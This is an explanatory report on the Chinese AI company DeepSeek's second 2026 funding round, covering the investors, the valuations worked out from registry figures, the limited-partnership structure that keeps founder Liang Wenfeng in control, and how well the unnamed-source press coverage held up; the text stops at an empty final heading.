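# DeepSeek's second funding round of 2026: 105.5 billion yuan from Tencent, CATL and others

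## DeepSeek and its first outside money

The Chinese artificial intelligence company DeepSeek raised about 105.5 billion yuan (some $15.8 billion) in its second funding round of 2026, reportedly the largest round of any Chinese AI company. The internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL invested the most, about 10 billion yuan each. 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, for the business news outlet Yicai, that fundraising began in mid-July and that the new investors appeared in China's public company registry in November. DeepSeek had not commented on the amount by then.

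This was DeepSeek's second round of outside funding. The first, of about 51 billion yuan, had closed only in June 2026.

### The company and its founder

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in the eastern Chinese city of Hangzhou in July 2023 and runs it as chief executive. He also co-founded High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund, which trades on the output of computer models. By 2021, High-Flyer had built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 1 billion yuan, before the United States restricted sales of such chips to China. In April 2023 the fund announced a research group for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the full range of human abilities. Three months later it made the group a separate company, DeepSeek.

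High-Flyer continued to fund DeepSeek. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, describes DeepSeek as funded entirely from the hedge fund's balance sheet. Other reports say the money came from Liang's personal wealth, though for a hedge fund billionaire the two are nearly the same. DeepSeek had turned down money from Chinese venture capitalists and technology companies, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly seeks outside funding for the first time*. Sun (2026), in *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round*, sums up the company's principles in those years as "no fundraising, no IPO, and no commercialization". An IPO (initial public offering) is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange.

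Three of DeepSeek's models matter for the funding. R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025 that anyone may download, made the company famous outside China. V4 is a much larger model for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, in a "Pro" version and a cheaper "Flash" version (Muller, 2026, *China's DeepSeek launches preview of new AI model*). V4.1-Flash came out in September 2026, during the second round, with a new architecture that DeepSeek says needs less memory.

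### Why a low-cost company needed money

DeepSeek became known for building capable models at low cost. R1's disclosed training cost was $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for its base model, according to *DeepSeek's Reported US$7–10 Billion Funding Round* in the newsletter crossingriver. After a permanent discount, V4-Pro also cost users about 11 times less for input and 35 times less for output than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. But a figure like $294,000 covers a training run and excludes salaries, failed experiments and the machines that answer users' questions, and those costs were growing.

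Liang originally planned to raise a nominal sum, just enough to put a price on DeepSeek's stock options and stop rivals from poaching his staff, according to the Financial Times' *DeepSeek nears $45bn valuation as China's 'Big Fund' leads investment talks*. Luo Fuli, who had helped to develop the V3 model, left for the phone maker Xiaomi, and Guo Daya left for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Stock options usually make up most of an AI researcher's pay, and an option on shares that nobody has ever bought has no agreed value.

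DeepSeek's larger need was computing power. Reuters' *DeepSeek Slated to Raise $7 Billion in Maiden Funding Round* (2026) noted that the industry's attention had moved from chatbots to agents, which use far more of it, and that outside evaluations suggested V4 lagged the best American and Chinese models. The Information's *Anthropic's Mythos Spooked DeepSeek* (2026) cited three people familiar with Liang's thinking who gave a more specific trigger, the American company Anthropic's release of a preview of Mythos in April. Anthropic described the model as powerful enough to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek's $7.4bn raise is one symptom of China's AI cash surge* (2026), Liang concluded that matching such models would take far more data and computing power than DeepSeek had.

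These explanations probably belong to different stages of the same fundraising. The first reported target, on 17 April, was at least $300 million at a valuation of at least $10 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Seeks to Raise Money at $10B-Plus Valuation* (2026), which cited The Information. Selling about 3 percent of the company on those terms would have set a price for staff options but raised very little for building data centres. The worry about Mythos fits the later target of about $7 billion much better. But even the first report listed computing resources alongside pay as a use of the money, so the two motives are not clearly separate. Every account of what Liang was thinking comes from anonymous sources.

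### Valuations, registered capital and limited partnerships

The reports on both rounds use a few financial terms, which an invented example can explain. Suppose a tea company has one owner and registered capital of 1 million yuan. Registered capital is the nominal capital that a Chinese company records with the authorities. It determines each owner's share and is usually far below what investors have paid.

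Two investors and the owner agree that the tea company is worth 80 million yuan before the investment, which is its pre-money valuation. Together the investors pay in 20 million. Adding this cash to the existing business gives a post-money valuation of 100 million, so the investors own 20 percent. To record their share, the company raises its registered capital by 250,000 yuan, which is 20 percent of the new total of 1.25 million. The other 19.75 million goes into the company's reserves. Anyone who looks up the company in the registry will see the 250,000 yuan of new capital and the investors' 20 percent stake, but can't work out from these two numbers that they paid 20 million.

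Now suppose the investors pay through a limited partnership, a fund in which limited partners supply the money and a general partner makes the decisions. The partnership becomes the tea company's shareholder, and the investors own parts of the partnership. If the tea company's owner is also the general partner, he casts the votes that go with the investors' 20 percent, so he still controls every vote after selling a fifth of his company. An investor who supplied 15 of the 20 million holds 75 percent of the partnership, which gives him a look-through stake of 15 percent in the tea company (75 percent of 20 percent). He has a claim on 15 percent of the company's value but no say in how the owner runs it.

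### From $10 billion to more than $50 billion

DeepSeek's proposed valuation rose while negotiations were still under way. In the week after the first report, Tencent and its rival Alibaba were in talks to invest, and the valuation under discussion had passed $20 billion, according to The Information's *Tencent, Alibaba in Talks to Invest in DeepSeek* (2026). By 6 May, reports put the valuation at $45 billion to $50 billion and the fundraising target at up to $7.35 billion (Fortune, 2026).

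In late April, Liang raised DeepSeek's registered capital from 10 million to 15 million yuan with his own money, which lifted his direct stake from 1 percent to 34 percent. Liu reported in *DeepSeek Founder Raises Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital* that a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en held the remaining 66 percent and that Liang's effective ownership came to 84.3 percent. The Financial Times put the share he controlled, through personal holdings and affiliated groups, at 89.5 percent; as with the tea company, control can exceed ownership. The choice of 34 percent was almost certainly deliberate. Digitimes pointed out that a special resolution under China's Company Law needs two thirds of the votes, so a holder of more than one third can block changes to the charter, changes of capital, mergers and dissolution. The veto added little at first, because Liang already owned more than four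 fifths of the company, but it would matter if later investors diluted the rest of his stake.

It was less clear who would lead the round. In early May four people told the Financial Times that the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (the "Big Fund"), the state's main vehicle for investing in semiconductors, was seeking to do so, and Fortune wrote that the first cheque had come from the Chinese government. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that when the round closed, the largest contributor was Liang himself. State money came instead through the National AI Industry Investment Fund, whose main backer is the Big Fund, and made up only about 2 percent of the total, according to The Information's figures in 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026).

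The Information broke the news of the closing in mid-June. Citing two people with direct knowledge, Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026) reported in *DeepSeek Closes Record $7 Billion-Plus Funding with Unusual Deal Structure* that DeepSeek had raised more than 50 billion yuan at a valuation of more than $50 billion. The breakdown below combines several reports. EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round* gives most of the amounts, and 智东西 adds the amount invested by the investment firm Monolith.

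| Investor | Business | Billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek's founder | 20 |
| Tencent | internet and games | 10 |
| CATL and its chairman | batteries | 5 |
| JD.com | online retail | 3 |
| NetEase | games | 3 |
| IDG Capital | investment firm | 3 |
| Monolith | investment firm | 3 |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | state fund | 1 |

These sums add up to 48 billion yuan. Smaller investors must account for most of the difference from the reported 51 billion. At least two more firms, Loyal Valley Capital (正心谷) and Shixiang (拾象), took part, according to *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026). Alibaba, which had been in talks in April, is not on the list. Two fifths of the money was Liang's own, so DeepSeek's first outside money came to about 31 billion yuan, or $4.6 billion.

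Reports of the final valuation differed. Reuters' sources expected 350 to 400 billion yuan post-money, and Jiang's source put it at about 400 billion. The best evidence came a month later, in a stock exchange filing by the luggage maker Anhui Korrun, an indirect investor. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around 52 billion*, calculated that the filing implied 350.88 billion yuan ($51.8 billion). Part of the last reported rise, from $45 billion in May to more than $50 billion in June, may only reflect the difference between pre-money and post-money valuations. A company worth 351 billion yuan after taking in 51 billion was worth 300 billion before, or about $44 billion. The press seldom said which kind of valuation it meant.

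In mid-July, the registry showed that DeepSeek's registered capital had grown to 16.4475 million yuan and that it had two new shareholders, the National AI Industry Investment Fund with about 0.28 percent and a limited partnership called Hangzhou Chengli, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地* (2026). The capital added since April is 8.8 percent of the new total, and 8.8 percent of 350.88 billion yuan is about 31 billion, matching the outsiders' part of the round. The increase does not appear to include Liang's 20 billion, which may have paid for the shares he took in April, though no report confirms that.

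### The terms

Apart from the state fund, the outside investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang managed. They received no voting rights in DeepSeek and may not sell for five years (a lock-up). Sultan noted in *China's DeepSeek closes over $7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* that Reuters could not immediately verify these terms when The Information published them. Later registry entries support the reports of Liang's control. According to 刘, he owns 99 percent of Hangzhou Chengce, the general partner of Hangzhou Chengli. Press reports remain the only evidence for the lock-up, which is a private contract.

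In return, the investors got privileged access to financial information and priority in later rounds. Sun also reports, from a person familiar with the matter, that Liang's team demanded proof of every limited partner's identity in the participating funds, so that shares could not end up with unknown owners. Investors accepted all this at five times the price under discussion in April, which suggests that Liang had the stronger bargaining position. He had told investors that he put AGI ahead of short-term profit, and the terms also protected that research programme.

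Unlike the other investors, the National AI Industry Investment Fund bought its shares directly from DeepSeek, votes at shareholders' meetings and is exempt from the lock-up. Its 0.28 percent stake is too small to decide a vote, and the freedom to sell is worth more financially than the voting rights. Holding shares directly also gives the state fund a standing that Tencent, which invested ten times as much, does not have.

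DeepSeek opened its second round in July, about a month after closing the first. A person close to the deal told 杨 that the earlier investors could secure their allocations before newcomers. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reported that the newcomers had to accept the same separation of money and votes. Their money went into a second limited partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, again with Hangzhou Chengce as general partner.

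## What press reports from unnamed sources said about the round

Until the company registry changed in November, nearly everything known about the second round came from unnamed sources who spoke to reporters. The Financial Times, The Information, the South China Morning Post, Bloomberg, Reuters and the Chinese business magazine Caijing each had their own sources. Most other coverage repeated reporting from one of these six.

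### The start in July

The Financial Times first reported the round on 14 July 2026. According to ChinaTechNews.com's summary of that report, *China's DeepSeek considers new fundraising after first round* (2026), DeepSeek had begun preliminary talks with new investors that week at a pre-money valuation of about $71 billion.

The Information and the South China Morning Post followed on 15 July, Chinese time, about an hour apart. The Information cited three people with knowledge of the matter and put the target at 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). *China’s DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round* (Jiang, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, cited at least two people and put the pre-money valuation at about $70 billion. One said DeepSeek was raising money again so soon because the first round had admitted only a few selected backers and others still wanted to invest.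 Another warned that the talks were at an early stage and that the valuation could change.

Bloomberg's first figure for the size of the round was much lower. Fan and Li (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek wanted at least 10 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion, and that the sum could rise if more investors signed on. But 10 billion was a minimum, while The Information's 50 billion was the amount DeepSeek hoped for. In October, Bloomberg also gave 50 billion as the original aim. The valuation matched the Financial Times's figure, since 480 billion yuan was about $71 billion at the exchange rate of the time.

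### Why DeepSeek paused and resumed

Fan and Li reported on 25 July that DeepSeek had suspended the round. The company had told some prospective investors verbally that they would not sign agreements in the coming days as expected. A few days earlier, a transcript of a meeting between Liang and unidentified people had spread online. In it, the speaker discussed the Chinese industry's reliance on Nvidia chips and its persistent lag behind the United States. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript. Bloomberg's sources said the pause stemmed "in part" from Liang's frustration at online reports of what he had told investors during the first round, but the article gives no other reasons.

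Caijing confirmed the pause from its own contacts. *DeepSeek重启融资，投前估值5000亿元* (邹, 2026) cites several investors who said that the round had started by mid-July at the latest and had stopped suddenly at the end of the month. Some investors on the waiting list had heard that the signing was on hold. 邹 cited only media coverage of 26 July for the cause, and that coverage also named Liang's annoyance as one reason. It appeared a day after Bloomberg's article and probably derives from it, so the explanation may rest on Bloomberg's reporting alone.

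The explanation is still believable. During the first round, Liang's team had already demanded proof of who was behind each participating fund. A founder that cautious would have good reason to pause and recheck who he was dealing with after a leak from an investor meeting.

Problems with DeepSeek's next model may also have played a part. In late July an investor close to the company told 邹 that it was under considerable pressure in training a new model. DeepSeek had planned to release the final version of V4 in mid-July, but by 31 July it had only put V4-Flash into public testing. A new model would have strengthened DeepSeek's position, because a release can quickly change investors' appetite for an AI company. Holders of allocations in DeepSeek's rival Moonshot had struggled to find buyers in June, but after Moonshot released Kimi K3, some sellers of existing shares immediately raised their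 prices. DeepSeek's fundraising resumed within days of the V4-Flash release, though that may be a coincidence.

Caijing reported on 4 August that DeepSeek had restarted the round. Citing several people involved in the deal, it wrote that DeepSeek was again seeking 50 billion yuan, now at a pre-money valuation of about 500 billion, and planned to sign in late August. DeepSeek and the investors in the talks wanted to keep a low profile this time. Some firms that had been in active contact with the company said nobody had told them of the restart.

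Bloomberg followed on 6 August with a report that gave a similar size and price and added that Monolith was in talks to join. It cautioned that the amount, timing and list of investors could all change, according to Dina (2026) in *DeepSeek raises $8bn and buys into a robot maker*.

None of these people gave a direct reason for the restart. The most likely reason is that DeepSeek still needed money and investors still wanted to provide it. Dina, citing Bloomberg, adds that DeepSeek planned to spend part of the money on its own data centres, which it still needed after the leak. One participant told 邹 that investors had offered more than 100 billion yuan in the first round, which raised only about half of that. The quieter approach after the restart is also consistent with publicity having been the main problem.

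### From 50 billion yuan to 105.5 billion

On 25 August, The Information reported that the round was going "full steam ahead", citing two people with knowledge of DeepSeek's finances. Two days later, several participating investors told Caijing that it was nearly finished, still with a target of 50 billion yuan and a pre-money valuation of 500 billion, as 邹 reported in a follow-up article. The round closed about two months later, after doubling in size.

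Bloomberg reported the next original figure on 6 October. Citing people familiar with the matter, it said DeepSeek was close to securing at least 80 billion yuan ($12 billion), according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026). DeepSeek had first sought about 50 billion, and investors had committed more. The term sheets already signed could bring the total close to 100 billion. A term sheet sets out the main conditions of an investment before the parties sign binding contracts, and investors can usually still withdraw.

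Later reports disagreed about whether the 80 billion yuan had been a target. China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) reported on 22 October, citing Bloomberg, that DeepSeek had raised its target at least twice, from 50 billion to 80 billion and then to about 100 billion. But Bloomberg's 6 October report, as relayed by TechNode, said DeepSeek was about to receive at least 80 billion, and gave 50 billion as the only target.

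The account from 6 October is the better guide, because Bloomberg published it during the negotiations and distinguished what DeepSeek had asked for from what investors had promised. DeepSeek may also have adopted 80 billion yuan as a formal target for a time. If so, it did so in the few weeks after 27 August, when Caijing's sources still gave a figure of 50 billion, and by 6 October the signed term sheets already exceeded the new target.

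Bloomberg raised its figure to about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion) on 22 October, again citing people familiar with the talks. Reuters could not verify this at first, as EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports DeepSeek Round at 100 Billion Yuan, About Twice June Raise* (2026) noted. But the same day, two people familiar with the matter also told Reuters that the round was about 100 billion yuan. They expected it to close within days but said the financial terms could still change, according to China Daily.

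The most exact figure appeared on 30 October in The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, which put the round at nearly $16 billion and dated it to that month. The article cited "details of the round obtained by The Information", whereas most earlier reports had cited people. A Chinese summary of the article by 杨 for the technology site DoNews gave the sum as 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors.

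The Information's report is the best single one on the size of the round. It gives the total to the nearest half billion yuan and includes sums for individual investors, which suggests that its reporters had seen a document or a list. The total agrees with the "about 100 billion" that Bloomberg and Reuters had published eight days earlier, but their reports support only the rough size. The Information is the only original source among the press reports for the more precise figure of 105.5 billion.

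### Why the round doubled

Reporters gave three reasons for the increase. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, linked the larger sum to a surge of investor interest after DeepSeek released its latest model. According to 杨, The Information reported on 30 October that DeepSeek doubled the round partway through because Nvidia's high-end chips kept getting more expensive and because the company wanted protection against an AI bubble.

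Strong investor demand is the best supported of the unnamed sources' claims. Bloomberg's sources reported it in October, one of the South China Morning Post's sources had described investors left out of the first round, and Caijing's source had estimated that at least 50 billion yuan of offers went unused in June. DeepSeek could be selective. When a manager at a state-owned fund asked for an allocation, his contact told him to write a paragraph on how his institution could help DeepSeek, 邹 reported.

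Demand explains why DeepSeek could raise more, but not why it did, since it could instead have sold the same number of shares at a higher price. DeepSeek seems to have kept the price almost unchanged. In August, Caijing reported a pre-money valuation of about 500 billion yuan ($74 billion), and Radar Digital's *DeepSeek reportedly raised US$ 15 billion with Tencent and CATL* (2026) still gave about $75 billion on 22 October. At 500 billion yuan, raising 50 billion means selling about 9 percent of the company (50 out of 550), while raising 105.5 billion means selling about 17 percent (105.5 out of 605.5).

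DeepSeek apparently gave up almost twice as much of the company for twice the cash, which suggests that it wanted the cash. But there are other possible explanations. Investors who had already agreed to the August price might have objected if it rose before signing. 邹's sources also said that Liang preferred industrial companies that could help DeepSeek with supplies or customers, so he may have made room for more of them. Still, the unchanged price fits The Information's account better than it fits the idea that demand alone drove the increase.

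Higher chip prices are the more plausible of the two motives that The Information reported. DeepSeek was planning its own data centres, and more expensive chips would raise the cost of building them. This does not confirm that DeepSeek doubled the round for that reason.

There is less evidence that DeepSeek wanted a reserve in case an AI bubble burst. No other newsroom reported this motive, and a wish to be cautious is harder to check against outside evidence than the price of chips. The motive does make sense, because DeepSeek might find no investors if enthusiasm for AI collapsed, and with money raised beforehand it could keep training models while its rivals cut back.

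### How reliable the reports are

Some articles about the round repeat other outlets' reporting, so the number of articles is a poor measure of how well its details are supported. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly reopens talks on a RMB50 billion second funding round* (2026), for example, drew on the Chinese site IT Home for the terms that Caijing had reported the day before. The Express Tribune's *China's DeepSeek considers new fundraising after first round, FT reports* (2026) carried a Reuters dispatch on the Financial Times' story, so all three outlets' accounts came from a single piece of reporting.

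Some reports also contained errors or overstatements. *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) treated the leaked remarks as genuine, although Bloomberg had not verified them. *China’s DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion* (Zhang, 2026) put the restart about a month after the suspension, when it was closer to ten days. The headline of Dina's early August article said that DeepSeek "raises $8bn", but the text reported that the company was still seeking the money.

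Reports from the six original newsrooms are better evidence, but they may not be fully independent of each other either. Only a few dozen investors and their advisers knew the details, and the same person could have spoken to several reporters. Many of these people also had something to gain, since anyone who had bought into DeepSeek in June would welcome reports of a higher valuation, and anyone selling allocations would welcome reports of heavy demand. When Bloomberg and Reuters agree, the story is very unlikely to be invented, but both could be repeating the same exaggeration.

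The reports were right that DeepSeek would raise a second round at a much higher price than the first, and the valuation hardly changed between July and October. Tencent and CATL were among the expected investors in August and among the largest in October. The reports got the size right only near the end. Until the last days of August, every source who gave a target said 50 billion yuan, less than half the final sum. That figure was probably accurate at the time, because the plan changed.

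The reports were least accurate about timing. Caijing's sources expected DeepSeek to sign in late August, but the round closed in October. The reports also gave different dates for the first round. The Financial Times said it was completed around the end of May, according to ChinaTechNews.com, while The Information and Caijing said June.

Unnamed sources also can't establish the final terms, which are in private contracts. One participant told 邹 in August that the lock-up might fall from five years to three because of the planned stock market listing, and that first-round investors were negotiating changes to their own agreements. Negotiations were still under way, so the final terms may differ.

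DeepSeek stayed silent about these reports into November. It did not immediately respond to the Financial Times or Bloomberg in July, and it did not reply to Caijing before either of the August articles appeared. It also did not respond to Bloomberg in October, when the request arrived during a public holiday. This silence is weak evidence for or against the reports, because companies often decline to discuss a deal before it closes.

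## What the company registry shows and what it leaves out

The first public record of the second round is a change in China's company registry dated 17 November 2026, which 钛媒体's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地* (2026) and other articles reported two days later. A company has to file such changes itself, and its owners' shares depend on them, so the registry is much better evidence than unnamed sources on who owns how much of DeepSeek. Its figures are exact enough to test the sums reported in the press, although it does not record what the owners paid.

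### The changes of November

DeepSeek's registered capital rose 21.1 percent, from 16,447,496 to 19,918,707 yuan. The technology site IT Home looked up these figures in the official registry, according to 金融界's *知乎宣布间接投资DeepSeek，股价应声大涨10%* (2026). Many other outlets relied on Tianyancha and Qichacha, two apps that republish registry data.

DeepSeek also gained a new shareholder, the limited partnership Hangzhou Chengyan. It holds 3,438,974 yuan of the registered capital, or 17.265 percent, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026).

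刘 reported that Chengyan was set up in August 2026, the month DeepSeek restarted its talks with investors. At first its only partners were Liang and his company Hangzhou Chengce, whose contributions totaled 6,000 yuan. Liang left in November, and 31 new partners joined. The 32 partners' registered contributions then totaled 3.438979 billion yuan, according to 杨. A Tencent subsidiary accounts for 9.5653 percent of that sum, as do three CATL funds combined.

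The 17 November date refers only to registration. Press reports had put the closing in October, and the registry does not show when the investors paid, or whether all of them have. 智东西 lists Chengyan's 3,438,974 yuan as subscribed capital, meaning capital a shareholder has committed to pay in.

### Why 105.5 billion yuan is not a registry figure

The 105.5 billion yuan figure comes from the press, though it is easy to mistake for a registry figure because most articles about the registry change also mention it. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* states that the filing does not disclose the size of the financing. 红星资本局's *31家出资主体现身，DeepSeek第二轮融资落地，或创国内AI行业最高纪录* (2026) attributes the amount to people with knowledge of the deal, who gave the Securities Times and other outlets a range of 100 to 105.5 billion yuan.

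The registry lists two sums for Chengyan. Chengyan holds about 3.4 million yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital, a figure that, like the tea company's 250,000 yuan, only determines the size of a stake. Chengyan's own partners have registered contributions of about 3.4 billion yuan, 1,000 times as much.

The 3.4 billion yuan looks more like a real payment, but it can't be the price either. If the investors had paid only that much for 17.265 percent, all of DeepSeek would be worth about 20 billion yuan, less than half of what the company raised in its first round.

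The factor of 1,000 is exact. Hangzhou Chengce held 83.33 percent of the original 6,000 yuan, or 5,000 yuan. Subtracting that from Chengyan's total leaves 3,438,974,000 yuan for the 31 investors, which is 1,000 times the 3,438,974 yuan that Chengyan holds in DeepSeek. Whoever set up the partnership must have chosen this ratio for bookkeeping, presumably to make each investor's share of DeepSeek easy to calculate. For example, Tencent's registered contribution is 328.949 million yuan, so Tencent indirectly holds 328,949 yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital.

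### Working out the price

The price can be calculated from the registered contributions once one investor's actual payment is known. 智东西, citing The Information, reported that Tencent paid 10 billion yuan. Tencent's registered contribution to Chengyan is 328.949 million yuan, so it paid 30.4 yuan for each yuan registered. Each yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital corresponds to 1,000 yuan registered in Chengyan, so it cost about 30,400 yuan.

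At this price, the registry figures have the following values:

| Part of DeepSeek's registered capital | Yuan | Value in billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 16,447,496 | 500.0 |
| New, held by Hangzhou Chengyan | 3,438,974 | 104.5 |
| New, held outside Hangzhou Chengyan | 32,237 | 0.98 |
| After the round | 19,918,707 | 605.5 |

DeepSeek was thus worth 500 billion yuan before the investment, raised 105.5 billion and was worth 605.5 billion afterwards. The first two figures match the press reports. Caijing's sources had given a pre-money valuation of 500 billion since August, and as late as 13 October they said that doubling the round had not raised that valuation, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek二轮融资增至1000亿元，投前估值约5000亿元* (2026).

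The calculation assumes that Tencent paid 10 billion yuan, that the other investors paid the same price, and that the registered capital covers all of DeepSeek's shares.

The registry is a good check on Tencent's payment. An investor who puts 10 billion yuan into a company worth 500 billion before the investment should receive new shares equal to 2 percent of the existing ones. Two percent of the old registered capital of 16,447,496 yuan is 328,949.92 yuan, and Tencent's look-through part is 328,949 yuan. At a pre-money valuation of 510 billion, that part would have been only about 322,500 yuan.

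Such a close match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Caijing reported the valuation, and a different newsroom, The Information, reported Tencent's payment. But the registry shows only the ratio between the two sums. A payment of 9 billion yuan at a valuation of 450 billion would have produced the same entry, so this comparison would not reveal an error that inflated both sums by the same proportion.

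The known registered contributions also fit the assumption of a single price. The appliance maker Midea and the phone maker vivo registered 98.684 million yuan each, and the electronics manufacturer Luxshare registered 95.395 million, 钛媒体 reported. At 30.4 to 1, these convert to 3 billion, 3 billion and 2.9 billion yuan. Investors normally commit round sums, and if any of the three had paid a different price, this conversion would probably have given an uneven figure. The amounts are also within the 1 to 3 billion yuan range that The Information gave for companies of this kind.

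Another check does not depend on unnamed sources. The Monolith fund, through which several listed companies invested, contributed 7.174 percent of Chengyan's registered total. That is about 246.7 million yuan, or 7.5 billion at the calculated price. On 22 October the games company Perfect World, one of the fund's investors, announced that the fund had finished raising money at 7.52 billion yuan, according to 虎嗅's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026). Unless the fund borrowed or raised more later, it can't have paid more than that, which caps the pre-money valuation at about 501 billion yuan.

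The website operator Zhihu, another investor in the Monolith fund, announced on 23 November that the fund had obtained a "low single-digit" percentage of DeepSeek, 金融界 reported. That is consistent with the indirect stake of 1.24 percent (7.174 percent of 17.265 percent) calculated from the registry. Zhihu's wording is too vague to check the price, but it confirms that the fund's holding in Chengyan amounts to a stake in DeepSeek.

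Each existing share gained about 42 percent in value between the two rounds, within a few months. Baptista had calculated the first round's post-money valuation, 350.88 billion yuan, from a stock exchange filing in July, when the registered capital already stood at 16,447,496 yuan. The registered capital had not changed when the second round began, so that valuation is directly comparable with the second round's pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan.

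### The missing 10 billion yuan

Only the calculated post-money valuation differs from the usual press figure. Most reports give 615.5 billion yuan, which is 10 billion more. TechHorizon's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光* (2026) had already reported that figure on 30 October, attributing it to foreign media and their unnamed sources. Yicai Global and others repeated it when the registry changed.

Rounding does not explain the difference. If Tencent had paid 10.05 billion yuan instead of 10 billion, the post-money valuation would still be only about 608.6 billion. The reported size of the round also gives the lower figure, independently of Tencent's payment. The new capital makes up 17.43 percent of DeepSeek's total, and 105.5 billion yuan is 17.43 percent of about 605.4 billion.

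The 615.5 billion yuan figure is exactly 510 billion more than the 105.5 billion yuan round, so someone may have added the round to a pre-money valuation of 510 billion. But a price based on that valuation conflicts with the registry and with the size of the Monolith fund, which would have needed 7.65 billion yuan to buy its stake and had raised 7.52 billion.

A better explanation would be shares that DeepSeek has promised but not yet issued, such as staff stock options. These do not appear in the registered capital, but investors often count them when they value a company. Reports of DeepSeek's valuation in the first round differed for this reason. According to 虎嗅, the company was worth 350 billion yuan before that round excluding a new option pool of 5 percent, and about 367.5 billion including it.

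In the second round, unissued shares worth 10 billion yuan would be about 1.6 percent of the company. Including them would raise the valuation to 615.5 billion yuan without changing the price anyone paid. But the whole 5 percent pool would be worth roughly 25 billion yuan at the new price, so unissued shares explain the gap only if part of the pool is left out or already in the registered capital. No report links the gap to options, and it could also be an arithmetic mistake.

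信報's *AI丨DeepSeek最新估值或達6078億元人民幣* cited market sources for a third, less noticed figure, a post-money valuation of 607.8 billion yuan, with the same 105.5 billion raised. This may come from the calculation above with Chengyan's stake truncated from 17.265 to 17.2 percent, since dividing its investment of about 104.54 billion yuan by 17.2 percent gives 607.8 billion.

The best-supported valuation for the shares in the registry is 605.5 billion yuan. The figure usually given is less than 2 percent higher, which hardly affects comparisons with other companies.

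### New capital outside Hangzhou Chengyan

Chengyan took all but 32,237 yuan of the new registered capital. At the price Chengyan paid, the remainder would have cost about 980 million yuan. The published registry reports do not name its holder.

Tianyancha's notice of the change, which DoNews reprinted in *DeepSeek增资至约1992万*, lists Chengyan as the only new shareholder. If the notice is complete, the rest of the capital went to an existing direct shareholder. After the first round, the reported direct shareholders were Liang, his partnership Ningbo Cheng'en, the first-round partnership Hangzhou Chengli, and the National AI Industry Investment Fund.

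The state fund is the most likely of these. 智东西 reported, again citing The Information, that the fund had invested 1 billion yuan in the second round, the same as in the first. 红星资本局 also lists it among the second round's investors and puts its first investment at about 980 million yuan, which is the amount missing here. The fund is not one of Chengyan's partners, so its money must have entered DeepSeek another way. This is an inference from press reports that the registry extracts do not confirm.

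### How Liang keeps control

Hangzhou Chengce's share of Chengyan fell from 83.33 to 0.0001 percent in November because investors added 3.4 billion yuan to the partnership, while Chengce's 5,000 yuan stayed in. Liang owns 99 percent of Chengce, which remained the general partner and so still makes Chengyan's decisions.

Liang therefore decides, through Chengce, how Chengyan votes as a DeepSeek shareholder. The 31 investors, like most investors in the first round, have no votes in DeepSeek, 郑 reported.

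Liang's departure as a direct partner of Chengyan changed little, because he had contributed only 1,000 yuan and most of his DeepSeek stake was never in Chengyan. A Chinese limited partnership needs at least two partners, so he had probably joined to meet that minimum until the investors arrived. 智东西's headline accurately described the departure as separating Liang's personal share from the investors' money, but that share was only the 1,000 yuan.

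The arrangement matters more after this round because Liang's direct stake has shrunk. In April he had raised it to 34 percent, enough to veto special resolutions. The first round reduced it to about 31 percent, according to 虎嗅, and if he bought no more shares, the new capital would cut it to about 25.6 percent, too little for him to veto them on his own.

But Chengce also casts the votes of Hangzhou Chengli, which held 8.52 percent after the first round and would now hold about 7 percent. Together the two partnerships hold 24.3 percent of DeepSeek. With their votes and his own, Liang has almost exactly half, before counting the shares he holds through Ningbo Cheng'en. The outside investors' money diluted his veto but has therefore also helped to restore it. Liang's economic stake, direct and indirect, is about 67 percent by one estimate.

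The registry lists Pei Tian (裴湉) as DeepSeek's legal representative, the person who formally acts and signs for the company, according to DoNews. The post carries no votes at shareholders' meetings, so it does not weaken Liang's control.

The investors could do little to change these terms. Some asked for better conditions through their fund managers and were told there was basically no room for negotiation, a person familiar with the matter told 杨. At least one state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from joining such a structure. Participants also received relatively little material about DeepSeek. The first round's investors had obtained privileged access to financial information, but it is unclear whether the new investors got the same right.

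The partnership agreement is not public. It could require the investors' consent for certain decisions, or set conditions for replacing the general partner. The registry shows that Chengce is in charge of Chengyan, but only press reports support the claim that the investors have no say at all.

### Whether the five-year lock-up applies again

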